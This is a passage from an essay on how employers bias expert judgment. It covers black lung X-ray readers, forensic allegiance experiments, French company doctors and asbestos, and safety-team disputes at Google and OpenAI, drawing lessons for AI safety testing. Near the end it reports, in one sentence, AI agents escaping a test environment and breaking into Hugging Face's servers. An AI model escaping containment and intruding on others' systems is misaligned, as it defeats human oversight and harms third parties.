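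Friedman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking at doctors who had ever worked for an employer. These doctors called 77.2 percent of films negative when they gave a miner's first reading, which the Labor Department had paid for, and 90.2 percent when they gave a later reading, which someone else had paid for. Doctors who had ever worked for miners showed little difference (52.3 and 48.4 percent).

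The percentages pool everyone in the group, so they don't prove that the same doctors read films differently for different clients. If the strictest doctors did most of the company work and more moderate ones did most of the department's, the figures would differ even if no doctor changed his standards. Withheld readings could also produce the gap. Suppose a doctor calls 77 of 100 films negative and 23 positive, no matter who pays. If company lawyers discard 15 of the positive readings, 77 of the remaining 85 are negative, or about 91 percent.

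On the other hand, companies had the most reason to contest films that the first reader had called positive. The later films may therefore have shown more disease than average, in which case the 13-point gap understates the difference. The study is consistent with a change in judgment but does not prove one.

### Selection without dishonesty

Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish two explanations for such gaps. In a selection effect, lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. In an allegiance effect, experts come to favour a side after it hires them.

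Choosing which experts to hire can have a large effect on the evidence even if every expert is honest. Suppose ten B-readers honestly read the same large pile of films. The strictest calls 20 percent of them positive, the next 25 percent, and so on up to 65 percent, for an average of 42.5 percent. If a coal company hires only the three strictest, their average is 25 percent. If the miners' lawyers hire the three most lenient, theirs is 60 percent. A judge then sees a gap of 35 points between the two sides.

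Experts also select their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence, but also more likely to refuse such cases. The experts available for these cases may therefore support the death penalty more than their profession as a whole does.

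Selection could easily happen at an AI company. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't apply for jobs there, and managers may promote the testers whose judgment they find sensible. The company could end up with a safety team of honest people who worry less than most experts would, without ever asking anyone to worry less. Asking each of them to be more objective would not help, because the problem is who is on the team.

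### The 2013 experiment

Only an experiment that assigns experts to sides at random can separate the two effects. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran such an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for courts. They published it as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers offered free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders, on condition that participants return a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 experts who signed up, 108 returned. A lawyer met them, told some that he worked for the prosecution and others for the defence, gave each a 15-minute talk suited to that side, and left. All of them then scored the same three main files from real past cases. Only four guessed that the legal case was invented.

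On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 40-point scale, the prosecution's experts scored the main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Across both tools, the two groups' average scores differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations (*d* = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution score above about 80 percent of the defence scores.

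The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as might happen at a trial. In 29 percent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Normal scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. The differences were smaller on the other tool, the Static-99R, which is more structured and leaves less to the expert's judgment, according to a Palo Alto University article on training.

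The experts were assigned to sides at random and both sides paid the same, so neither selection nor the size of the fee can explain the result. The experts had only learned which side they were on and listened to its lawyer for 15 minutes. A real client could also offer more work later, so the effect in practice may be larger. But the difference is an average, and the researchers claimed an effect only among some of the experts.

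Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. They told each participant, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, but the difference was only just significant. They also found the case easier than those working for the court did, perhaps because the court's briefing presented both sides.

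Half the participants used a structured method that made them test each piece of evidence against several explanations, but it made no significant difference. The study was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a careful procedure may not protect someone who has already heard one side's account.

An AI company's risk report could have the same problem. Two authors might agree on the overall level of risk but emphasise different evidence, and most readers will see only the evidence in the report.

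### Pressure on doctors and nurses at work

Doctors and nurses who treat injured workers can face more direct pressure than the lawyer's one talk in the experiment. American employers with more than ten workers generally have to log injuries that need more than first aid, and a high injury count can raise a company's insurance costs or lose it a contract. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed a random sample of 1,131 occupational physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners for its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), and 504 replied.

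Fifty-three percent of respondents said they had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries or illnesses. More than a third said that officials or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker to several clinics until someone certified that first aid was enough. This crude form of selection can succeed even if all but one of the clinics refuse.

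Forty-seven percent of respondents said that pressure also came from the workers themselves. Some workers feared discipline, and some worksites gave prizes for low injury counts, so a worker who reported an injury could reduce his colleagues' chances of winning. Similarly, an AI tester whose finding delays a launch may disappoint colleagues whose company shares would gain value from the launch.

The survey measured how many people felt pressure but not how many gave in to it. More than half of the sample did not reply, and those who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to do so. But 44 percent of respondents thought the pressure had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of injury records, and 15 percent called the effect major.

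### Staff who feel unbiased

Most of the experts in the 2013 experiment did not know that someone was trying to influence them, unlike a doctor whose manager asks him to change a diagnosis. Afterwards Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* summarises other surveys, in which forensic evaluators also saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and thought willpower and introspection could correct it.

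Introspection is unlikely to detect a bias that affects which evidence seems important. An AI safety employee who finds no wish to please her employer has learned something about her motives, but little about whether her results are biased. Even if she is right that she is unbiased, the company may have selected her team for its optimism.

Experience may not help either, because it improves judgment only when people find out they were wrong. Wheeler said nobody had ever told him one of his readings was wrong, and he would accept correction only from a biopsy or autopsy by a pathologist with suitable credentials. AI testers may get even less feedback, because if a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the tester who called it safe could have been either right or lucky.

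The results from the two scoring tools suggest that bias is most likely to enter when a tester interprets her results. The tester with four worrying runs out of twenty would probably count four whoever paid her. Her employer would be more likely to affect whether she called the result noise and how much more testing she thought it deserved. The team can reduce this bias by deciding before the test how many worrying runs will require a delay.

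### Why disclosure may not be enough

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but the judges in black lung cases already knew which side had hired each expert. They had to find a specific flaw in Wheeler's opinion before they could discount it. Former judges told the Center for Public Integrity that the rules barred them from considering how he had read X-rays in other cases. A review board overturned decisions in four cases where judges had questioned him.

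Even a judge free to discount a paid opinion would not know by how much. In the example of the ten readers, each of the company's three experts could truthfully disclose the fee and swear it had not affected the reading, and the judge would still not learn that seven other readers would have found more disease. An expert who is unaware of her bias also cannot disclose it.

Disclosing a reader's overall record did work. Wheeler's readings were more damaging in total than any one was alone, and the Labor Department acted within months of the reporters adding them up. Friedman and colleagues want the department to publish such records every year. An AI company could similarly publish how often its safety staff, or the outside evaluators it chooses, have recommended delaying a release. If a team had never recommended a delay in fifty releases, all the models might have been safe, but outsiders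 would know to ask why.

Friedman and colleagues also propose that the Labor Department, rather than the parties, contact and pay the readers. The miner and the company could still choose their readers, but neither side could talk to a reader before the first reading was in. The department could mix in test films to check each reader's accuracy. These changes would reduce readers' allegiance to the side that chose them and make unfavourable readings harder to suppress, but each side could still choose a doctor like Wheeler. To prevent that, the department would have to assign the readers itself.

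Nobody has yet shown how well this would work for black lung claims, and an AI company could copy only part of it because its staff know who employs them. The company could sometimes hide which model they are judging by removing the labels from test transcripts and mixing the new model's transcripts with those of older models. People outside the product team could then assign the transcripts to scorers at random.

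## Company doctors protected by law: the French system

The proposed reform of black lung claims would stop coal companies from paying X-ray readers directly. In France, employers pay for company doctors but cannot dismiss one without permission from a labour inspector. Some version of this protection has existed for decades, yet many French company doctors said little about asbestos while it was killing workers. Employers can also ask the medical profession to discipline a doctor they cannot dismiss.

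### The job of the médecin du travail

French employers must provide their workers with an occupational physician, or *médecin du travail*. A large company may hire its own, while most firms pay to join a service shared with other employers. According to OPPBTP's *Article R4623-4 du Code du travail* (2022), a guide from the construction industry's safety body, an in-house doctor signs a contract with the employer, and a doctor in a shared service signs one with the service's president.

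The doctor's role is to prevent illness, not treat it. She examines workers, studies their jobs, advises them and the employer, and decides whether a worker is fit for a post. Her decisions can be expensive for the employer, who has to look for another suitable job for a worker she finds unfit and may end up dismissing him with compensation. An employer who disagrees with her opinion can challenge it in a labour court.

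The French code of medical ethics is part of the Public Health Code, so it has the force of law. It forbids salaried doctors to accept any limit their employer places on their professional independence, and requires them to put public health and the safety of people in the company first. In 2019 the profession's national disciplinary chamber gave a company doctor a warning for citing the employer's finances when she declared a worker unfit. The medical thesis *Evaluation du risque déontologique dans la pratique du médecin du travail* (Bossut, 2022) describes the case.

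The Labour Code gives the doctor free access to the workplace. If she finds a risk to workers' health, she can propose measures in writing, and an employer who rejects them must give reasons in writing. Staff representatives and the labour inspector can see both documents.

### How an employer dismisses a company doctor

The legal website French Business Law publishes the relevant articles of the Labour Code in French and English. A dismissal goes through these steps:

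1. The employer calls the doctor to an interview, as it would any employee. If it alleges serious misconduct, it can suspend her immediately.
2. The employer asks the works council for an opinion or, in a shared service, the committee that oversees the service. Shared services that employers and unions run jointly must also put the plan to their board. Article L4623-4 of the French Labour Code requires this consultation, but a vote against the dismissal does not stop it.
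3. The employer sends a request to the labour inspector within 15 days of the vote, with the minutes. If it has suspended the doctor, Article R4623-20 gives it ten days to consult and then 48 hours to send the request.
4. The inspector, a civil servant, hears both sides and consults a doctor who works for the labour inspectorate. Under Article L4623-5 of the French Labour Code, the dismissal can go ahead only if the inspector authorises it. A refusal also cancels any suspension.
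5. The losing side can appeal to the labour minister or an administrative court. If either overturns an authorisation, Article L4623-6 of the French Labour Code gives the doctor two months to ask for her old job or an equivalent one.

The code also covers less obvious ways to remove a doctor. An employer needs the inspector's involvement to end a fixed-term contract early or let it run out. When part of a health service moves to a new owner, Article L4623-5-3 requires the inspector to check that the doctor's transfer is unrelated to how she did her job.

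However, this protection depends on job title. Nurses in these services carry out many of the check-ups, and *Amendement n° 15*, by the deputies Dharréville, Brotherson and colleagues, proposed requiring an inspector's authorisation to dismiss them too. The National Assembly rejected it, so an employer can dismiss a nurse who finds a problem more easily than a doctor who finds the same one.

German law frees company doctors from instructions when they apply their medical expertise, and forbids employers to penalise them for doing their job. Where there is a works council, an employer needs its consent to remove a company doctor, but no state inspector has to approve the removal.

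### The international codes

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted its Occupational Health Services Convention (No. 161) in 1985. Article 10 gives occupational health staff "full professional independence from employers, workers, and their representatives". The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States has not. Governments report to the ILO on how they apply it, and a committee of experts can criticise them publicly, but the ILO cannot fine a company or reinstate a dismissed doctor.

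The International Commission on Occupational Health, a professional society, asks for the same independence in the 2014 third edition of its code of ethics. The code advises health professionals to ask for an ethics clause in their contracts that recognises their right to follow professional standards, and to put their concerns to senior management in writing if an employer will not deal with a hazard. The commission does not license anyone, so it has little power over a doctor who ignores the code and none over her employer. National law can partly make up for this. Italy, for example, requires company doctors to follow the code.

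The American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine tells its members to put people's health and safety first and to address conflicts of interest. It is a voluntary association, and state medical boards control doctors' licences. Companies are not members, so a company that presses its doctor to violate the college's code breaks no college rule.

The *Ordre des médecins* enforces France's code of medical ethics. It registers all practising doctors and can ban them from practice. But it disciplines only doctors, so an employer that pressures a company doctor has more to fear from the labour inspector.

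### The asbestos committee

In 1982 Dominique Moyen, the director of France's workplace safety institute, set up the Comité permanent amiante (permanent asbestos committee). It brought together manufacturers, civil servants, scientists and all but one of the main trade unions. The committee had no legal status and met in the offices of a public relations firm that the asbestos industry paid. It held 98 meetings before the ministries and unions withdrew in September 1995, according to the Senate inquiry report *Le bilan et les conséquences de la contamination par l'amiante* (Dériot and Godefroy, 2005).

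The committee promoted "controlled use", the idea that workers could handle asbestos safely enough if employers kept the dust below a limit. Researchers had already reported at a 1982 conference in Montreal that the existing limits did not prevent cancer. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a ban in 1986, the committee's scientific group replied that the American study contained nothing new and that its authors had no reputation in the field. The group recommended attacking the study as "pseudo-scientific".

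Patrick Brochard, a hospital doctor, represented occupational medicine on the committee from 1988 to 1995. He was a junior doctor when his superior, Professor Jean Bignon, asked him to join. Brochard told the senators that the doctors' task was to report on medical research and work out exposure limits that would allow industry to keep using asbestos until the government decided on a ban. Manufacturers and the industry ministry said there was no substitute, and the doctors believed them.

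Bignon warned the prime minister in 1977 that the industry was trying to sow doubt among doctors. In June 1995 he and Brochard wrote to the housing minister that the committee had done "very good work" for thirteen years. By the time of the Senate inquiry, Brochard thought the committee should never have existed and felt that industry had manipulated him. The senators wondered how anyone could be manipulated for years without sharing some of the committee's aims.

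Protection from dismissal would have made little difference to Brochard, because no asbestos company employed him. The committee asked him how to use asbestos more safely, and he could answer honestly and still help delay a ban. An AI company could put its safety staff in a similar position by asking them only which safeguards a new model needs, not whether to release it.

Doctors inside the factories had a more direct duty to the workers. A 1977 decree required them to explain the dangers of asbestos in person and to X-ray exposed workers every year. Trade unionists in Dunkirk told the inquiry that no company doctor had ever warned the workers there. Representatives of a victims' association said some doctors had called asbestos harmless, or no riskier than smoking. The head of the victims' association in Condé-sur-Noireau, a town with an asbestos factory, said the factory doctor had learned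 of the danger at conferences and took part in the asbestos committee. He thought the doctor had found it hard to oppose his employer.

These accounts come from victims and unions, and the company doctors remembered the period somewhat differently. Some in Dunkirk said they had seen cases of mesothelioma as early as 1966 but had taken years to understand how many jobs were dangerous. At the steel company Usinor, management reportedly ignored a doctor's warning in the late 1970s. Ellen Imbernon, a doctor who had worked for the state electricity company EDF, said that company doctors had not raised the alarm enough, but those who did, herself included, ran into serious trouble.

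Company doctors had weaker legal protection during the asbestos years. An employer could dismiss one with the works council's agreement, and needed the labour inspector's decision only if the council refused. In 2002, Parliament made the inspector's authorisation compulsory in every case. The doctors' conduct over asbestos is therefore evidence about the older rules, and more of them might have spoken up under the present ones.

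Jacques Barrot, a former labour minister, doubted that the doctors' lack of independence was to blame. He told the inquiry that even under the old rules, a competent and determined doctor who knew of a serious risk could have acted effectively. The senators gave more weight to the doctor's status as an employee of the company. Neither view easily explains the Usinor case, where the doctor did speak up but it made no difference.

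The inquiry also heard that company doctors worked in isolation, with no public health body to take up their warnings. The labour ministry had only about fifty medical inspectors and had close links with industry. Saint-Gobain, an asbestos manufacturer, hired Marianne Saux from the ministry in 1987, and she returned to the ministry in 1991 to head its occupational medicine section. A company executive said she had never worked on asbestos at Saint-Gobain. Still, a doctor at an asbestos factory might have hesitated to complain to her section.

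France banned asbestos in 1997. According to the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS's summary of the Senate report, asbestos had killed more than 35,000 people there between 1965 and the mid-1990s, and researchers expected another 100,000 deaths by 2025. When a parliamentary mission criticised company doctors for failing to raise the alarm, the government conceded the point in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, but objected that the mission had overlooked some recent reforms.

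### Employers' complaints to the medical order

The labour inspector decides whether a company doctor keeps her job, but does not control her licence. A complaint to the order goes first to a local council, which tries to settle it, then to a regional disciplinary chamber, and on appeal to a national one. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, can review the national chamber's decisions on points of law. In a parliamentary question, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale blamed a March 2007 decree for opening this procedure to employers.

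Dominique Huez was the occupational physician at EDF's nuclear power station in Chinon. In December 2011 he wrote a certificate linking a man's anxiety and depression to mistreatment at work. The man, who worked for the subcontractor Orys, used the certificate in a labour court case against the company and won. Orys complained to the medical order that Huez had relied on "simple statements" by the worker, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The regional chamber gave Huez a warning. In September 2016 the national chamber upheld the warning and ordered him to pay Orys 1,000 euros in costs, according to the same publication.

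Huez argued that an employer had no right to bring such a complaint. He also told Le Quotidien du Médecin that company doctors perform a public service and should have the safeguards that come with it. *Plainte contre un médecin chargé d'une mission de service public* (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, 2023) explains that patients and employers cannot themselves take doctors in public service before a disciplinary chamber, and that only certain authorities can, such as the health minister, a prosecutor or the order. Several associations of occupational physicians, including Huez's, asked the Conseil d'État to stop employers from complaining. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court refused, ruling in October 2017 that anyone, including an employer, may complain if a doctor's misconduct harms them directly and with enough certainty.

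The Conseil d'État ruled on Huez's certificate the following June, in a decision that AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 6 juin 2018, n° 405453* (2018) summarises. It held that a company doctor may certify a link between a worker's illness and his job, but only from what the doctor has personally observed in both the patient and the workplace. It let the warning stand. Bossut's thesis includes an anonymous 2016 case that seems to be the same one. In that case, the certificate supported the worker's decision eight months earlier to walk off a job over asbestos, at a company whose conditions the doctor did not know.

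The rule is reasonable in principle, because a patient can be mistaken about the cause of his depression, and a doctor may write a certificate accusing a manager who has had no chance to reply. David Kern would have met the French standard, since he had examined the sick workers in Rhode Island and visited their factory.

The penalties can be much harsher than a warning. In July 2016 a regional chamber banned Karine Djemil from practising medicine for six months after two employers complained, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. She had linked two women's poor health to alleged sexual and psychological harassment at work. Djemil appealed to the national chamber.

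In January 2024 the Paris region's chamber banned Jean-Louis Zylberberg for a year, with six months suspended, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The newspaper said he had declared workers at a maker of armoured doors unfit in 12 opinions between 2020 and 2022, and that the employer accused him of writing certificates to please the workers. So many opinions at one firm could mean that the work was harmful or that Zylberberg was too quick to declare people unfit. The employer could have challenged the opinions in a labour court, which could have ordered a medical investigation, but the deputy who raised Zylberberg's case in parliament said it had not done so. The national chamber scheduled his appeal for 20 January 2026, according to *Soutien à Jean-Louis Zylberberg* (2026), a statement by his trade union, the CGT.

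### What the order punishes

To see how typical such cases are, Bossut analysed 67 rulings on occupational physicians that the national chamber issued between 2000 and June 2022. Workers brought 45 of the complaints and employers 17. The chamber sanctioned the doctor in 24 cases, issuing 11 warnings, nine reprimands and four bans. Outcomes differed greatly by charge.

| Charge | Who complained | Complaints | Sanctions on this charge |
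|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or obliging certificate | Employers | 15 | 8 |
| Biased or obliging certificate | Workers | 4 | 0 |
| Lack of independence | Workers | 19 | 0 |
| Lack of independence | Employers | 2 | 0 |
| Breach of confidentiality | Workers | 23 | 4 |

The chamber sanctioned only one doctor for lack of independence, the one who had cited the employer's finances. The order's national council had complained in that case. No worker persuaded the chamber that a doctor had sided with the employer.

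This does not prove that the judges favoured employers. Many of the workers had misunderstood the doctor's role or had no evidence, and the sample leaves out all complaints that were settled or never appealed. But an employer's accusation is easier to prove. An employer who complains about a certificate can show it to the judges, while a worker who suspects that his doctor kept quiet to please the company usually has no document to show.

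A cautious doctor might conclude that it is safer to write less. The chamber noted in one case that a doctor need not issue a certificate unless regulations require it. Five of the six cases in the sample that arose from a certificate ended in a sanction. Under such a system, it would have been hard to punish Kenneth Smith for his silence about the X-rays at Johns-Manville unless a worker had obtained the films.

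A doctor can still write about harmful working conditions if she has investigated them. In 2014 the national chamber cancelled a sanction against a doctor who had blamed a "toxic" atmosphere in a notary's office for an employee's illness. She had seen other employees from the office, met the employer and alerted the labour inspector. In 2018 the chamber banned a doctor who had blamed working conditions for two men's depression without examining their jobs.

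Such investigations take time, and France is short of occupational physicians. Fewer than 5,000 cover more than 15 million workers, an average of over 3,000 each. The law lets a doctor enter any workplace she is responsible for, but she may not have time to visit it before a patient asks for a certificate.

### Whether protected doctors report more

No study seems to have measured whether French company doctors report more illness because employers cannot easily dismiss them. The 2002 reform would be hard to use as a test because it covered all of them at once, leaving no unprotected group for comparison. A comparison with the United States would have to account for differences in insurance, sick pay and medical culture. Counting the dismissal requests inspectors receive would not answer the question either, because a low number could mean that employers respect their doctors' independence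 or that the doctors give them no reason to object.

The French rules make it harder to remove a doctor who has spoken up. In France, Memorial Hospital would have had to go to a labour inspector before letting Kern's contract run out, and the inspector could have asked whether the decision was connected to his findings. This protection is stronger than a company's own promise not to retaliate because the inspector works for neither the doctor nor the employer.

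An AI company could copy part of the French system by contract, for example by agreeing not to dismiss or reassign a safety tester without the approval of an outside panel. That would help a tester who reported a worrying result and asked for a delay. It would not make the company delay the release, and it would do nothing about a colleague who had kept the same result to herself. The company could still sue a tester who disclosed her finding outside the company.

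The French rule on written replies might be easier to adopt. The tester would put her recommendation in writing, and an executive who rejected it would have to give written reasons. If an outside body could read both documents, the company would find it harder to ignore a warning the way Usinor reportedly did. The rule would still depend on the tester writing the warning.

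## Safety and ethics teams at Google and OpenAI

An American AI company can generally dismiss a safety researcher without outside permission, whereas a French employer needs a labour inspector's approval to dismiss a company doctor. Safety researchers therefore depend heavily on rules that the company writes and can change. At Google in 2020 and at OpenAI since 2023, researchers clashed with their employers over what they could publish, how much computing power they got and what they could say after leaving. Documents support some of their complaints, but others rest on the word of former employees, who often left unhappily.

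### Timnit Gebru's paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI. That autumn they and some colleagues wrote a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *Stochastic Parrots* argued that training large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, consumed a lot of energy, that the models picked up racist and sexist views from internet text, and that their fluent output could fool people into thinking the models understood it. Google was already using these models in its search engine.

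Google's researchers needed internal approval before submitting a paper to a journal or conference. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, later told staff that this review took two weeks and that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline. They got approval and submitted it, but in November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. According to Gebru, a manager read her the objections from a confidential document, and she could not find out who had made them.

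Dean said the paper omitted newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He may have been right about some of the omissions, and a journal reviewer might also have raised them. But removing the employees' names would have separated the paper from Google without correcting the omissions. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021.

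Gebru answered the demand with conditions for staying, including being told who had taken part in the review. She wrote that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list that Google's diversity work changed nothing. On 2 December Google ended her employment. Dean told staff she had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

Gebru and Google mostly agree about what the emails contained. Gebru had offered to leave at a later date if Google rejected her conditions. Google accepted her "resignation" but made it immediate because of her message to colleagues. Google therefore chose the date and the reason for it, so "dismissal" seems more accurate, even though she had raised the possibility of leaving.

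### What Google changed

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how the episode had affected staff and promised a review, but Google did not publish the findings. In February 2021 it fired Mitchell too. Google said she had moved confidential files and other employees' private data out of the company. She had been searching her old emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

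On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean announced new procedures for sensitive departures and said that diversity goals would count in senior executives' performance reviews. Google also promised its researchers a clearer review process, but none of these changes gave them the right to publish over a manager's objection.

Reuters had meanwhile obtained internal documents about the review. In 2020 Google added a stage for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or race. A manager had also told researchers working on one paper to "strike a positive tone". The complaint about Google's publication review therefore does not depend only on Gebru's account.

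Commercial secrecy later became a more common reason for delay. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. A company can legitimately keep a new training method from competitors, but a rule written for that purpose can also delay a paper about a product's faults.

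### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Experiments on large models need huge numbers of specialised chips, so OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to use over four years.

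The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would not grow as the company acquired more. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' commitments, pointed out that this might be quite little by 2027. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, that amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

Even so, OpenAI seems not to have kept the promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly denied its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published its usage records, which could settle the matter. The pledge is documented, but the evidence that OpenAI broke it comes from insiders, most of them anonymous.

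The most important exception is Leike, who resigned that May, in the same week as Sutskever, and explained his reasons on social media. He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew better than almost anyone how much computing power the team had received, but he gave no figures. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic, a competitor.

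Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record on safety and called for rigorous testing and close attention to feedback, but did not address the 20 percent. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would help the whole company meet its safety goals.

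### Silence in exchange for vested equity

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity, a share in the company's future profits that vested, or became theirs, in stages. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that employees who left could lose even their vested equity, which they would normally have expected to keep.

OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, usually within 60 days. It contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Under other company documents, OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign. It could also put pressure on people by excluding them from the sales it organised, which were usually the only way for employees to turn equity in the private company into cash.

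OpenAI's agreement created a new conflict of interest when employees left, which is when such conflicts normally end. Former employees stood to lose money they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, though he thought this would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. The secrecy clause helps explain why the public did not hear about the arrangement earlier.

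Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. As an executive, he was responsible for what he signed, even if he had not read it closely.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where the promise was mutual. This is the best documented of the charges against OpenAI, because the papers became public and the company admitted that the equity provision should never have been in them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took equity from anyone, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

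### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. Several signed anonymously. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that concerned them were not yet subject to any law. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

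- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away vested equity.
- Employees could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Employees could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- If other channels failed, a company would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public.

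The fourth principle is the most contentious. It resembles the medical working group's proposal to put the duty to report above any secrecy clause, but it would let an employee decide for herself when the other channels had failed. If she were wrong, she could release details that help someone build a weapon or break into a system.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. The lack of detail was partly excusable because OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality agreements still applied, even though the company had dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses 12 days earlier. Still, without details, readers could not tell whether the signatories had seen specific dangers or disagreed with the company's strategy.

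OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed out that employees already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline met part of the second principle, but OpenAI ran it itself.

### Reports of shorter testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. An unnamed member of the testing team told the paper that OpenAI had followed its rules but that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It had already said publicly that GPT-4o posed no more than a medium risk in any category.

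Eight people told the Financial Times, in a report published in April 2025, that OpenAI's testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, when they once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said automated tests had sped up the process, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

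Both sides could be right about this. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, and a test that took weeks in 2023 may need only hours now. But automation helps less with a surprising result, like the tester's four worrying runs out of twenty, because someone has to repeat and interpret it. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure unless the company also discloses which tests it ran and what it left unfinished.

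### Teams closed or moved

After Superalignment, OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most tasks. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. Fortune (2024) quoted his view that AI companies do not necessarily give safety "the attention it deserves by default", but he did not single out OpenAI. The company said it supported his decision to continue his research elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment and described this as routine reorganisation.

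*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Heidecke was leaving in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president. By the medical working group's standard, this was a step in the wrong direction because it put the people who judge the models under the same manager as the people who build them. The merger could also help, since safety researchers who work alongside developers may find problems earlier and get them fixed more easily.

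That month hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate leaders are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Financial Times counted this as the end of the team, while OpenAI said the team still existed and that these leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety.

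Whether anyone still sees all the results together matters more than what the company calls the arrangement. Someone who saw that a model was slightly better at biology, hacking and deception might worry more than three specialists who each saw only one of those results. Jain could combine the results, as could the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews models before release.

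### Two public resignations

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI builds and prices its models, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. ABC 10 News' *AI safety shake-up* gives the essay's title as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made". OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Hitzig worried because users had told the chatbot things about their health, relationships and work that they might never have told a search engine. She feared that a company dependent on advertising would come under growing pressure to break its own rules, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

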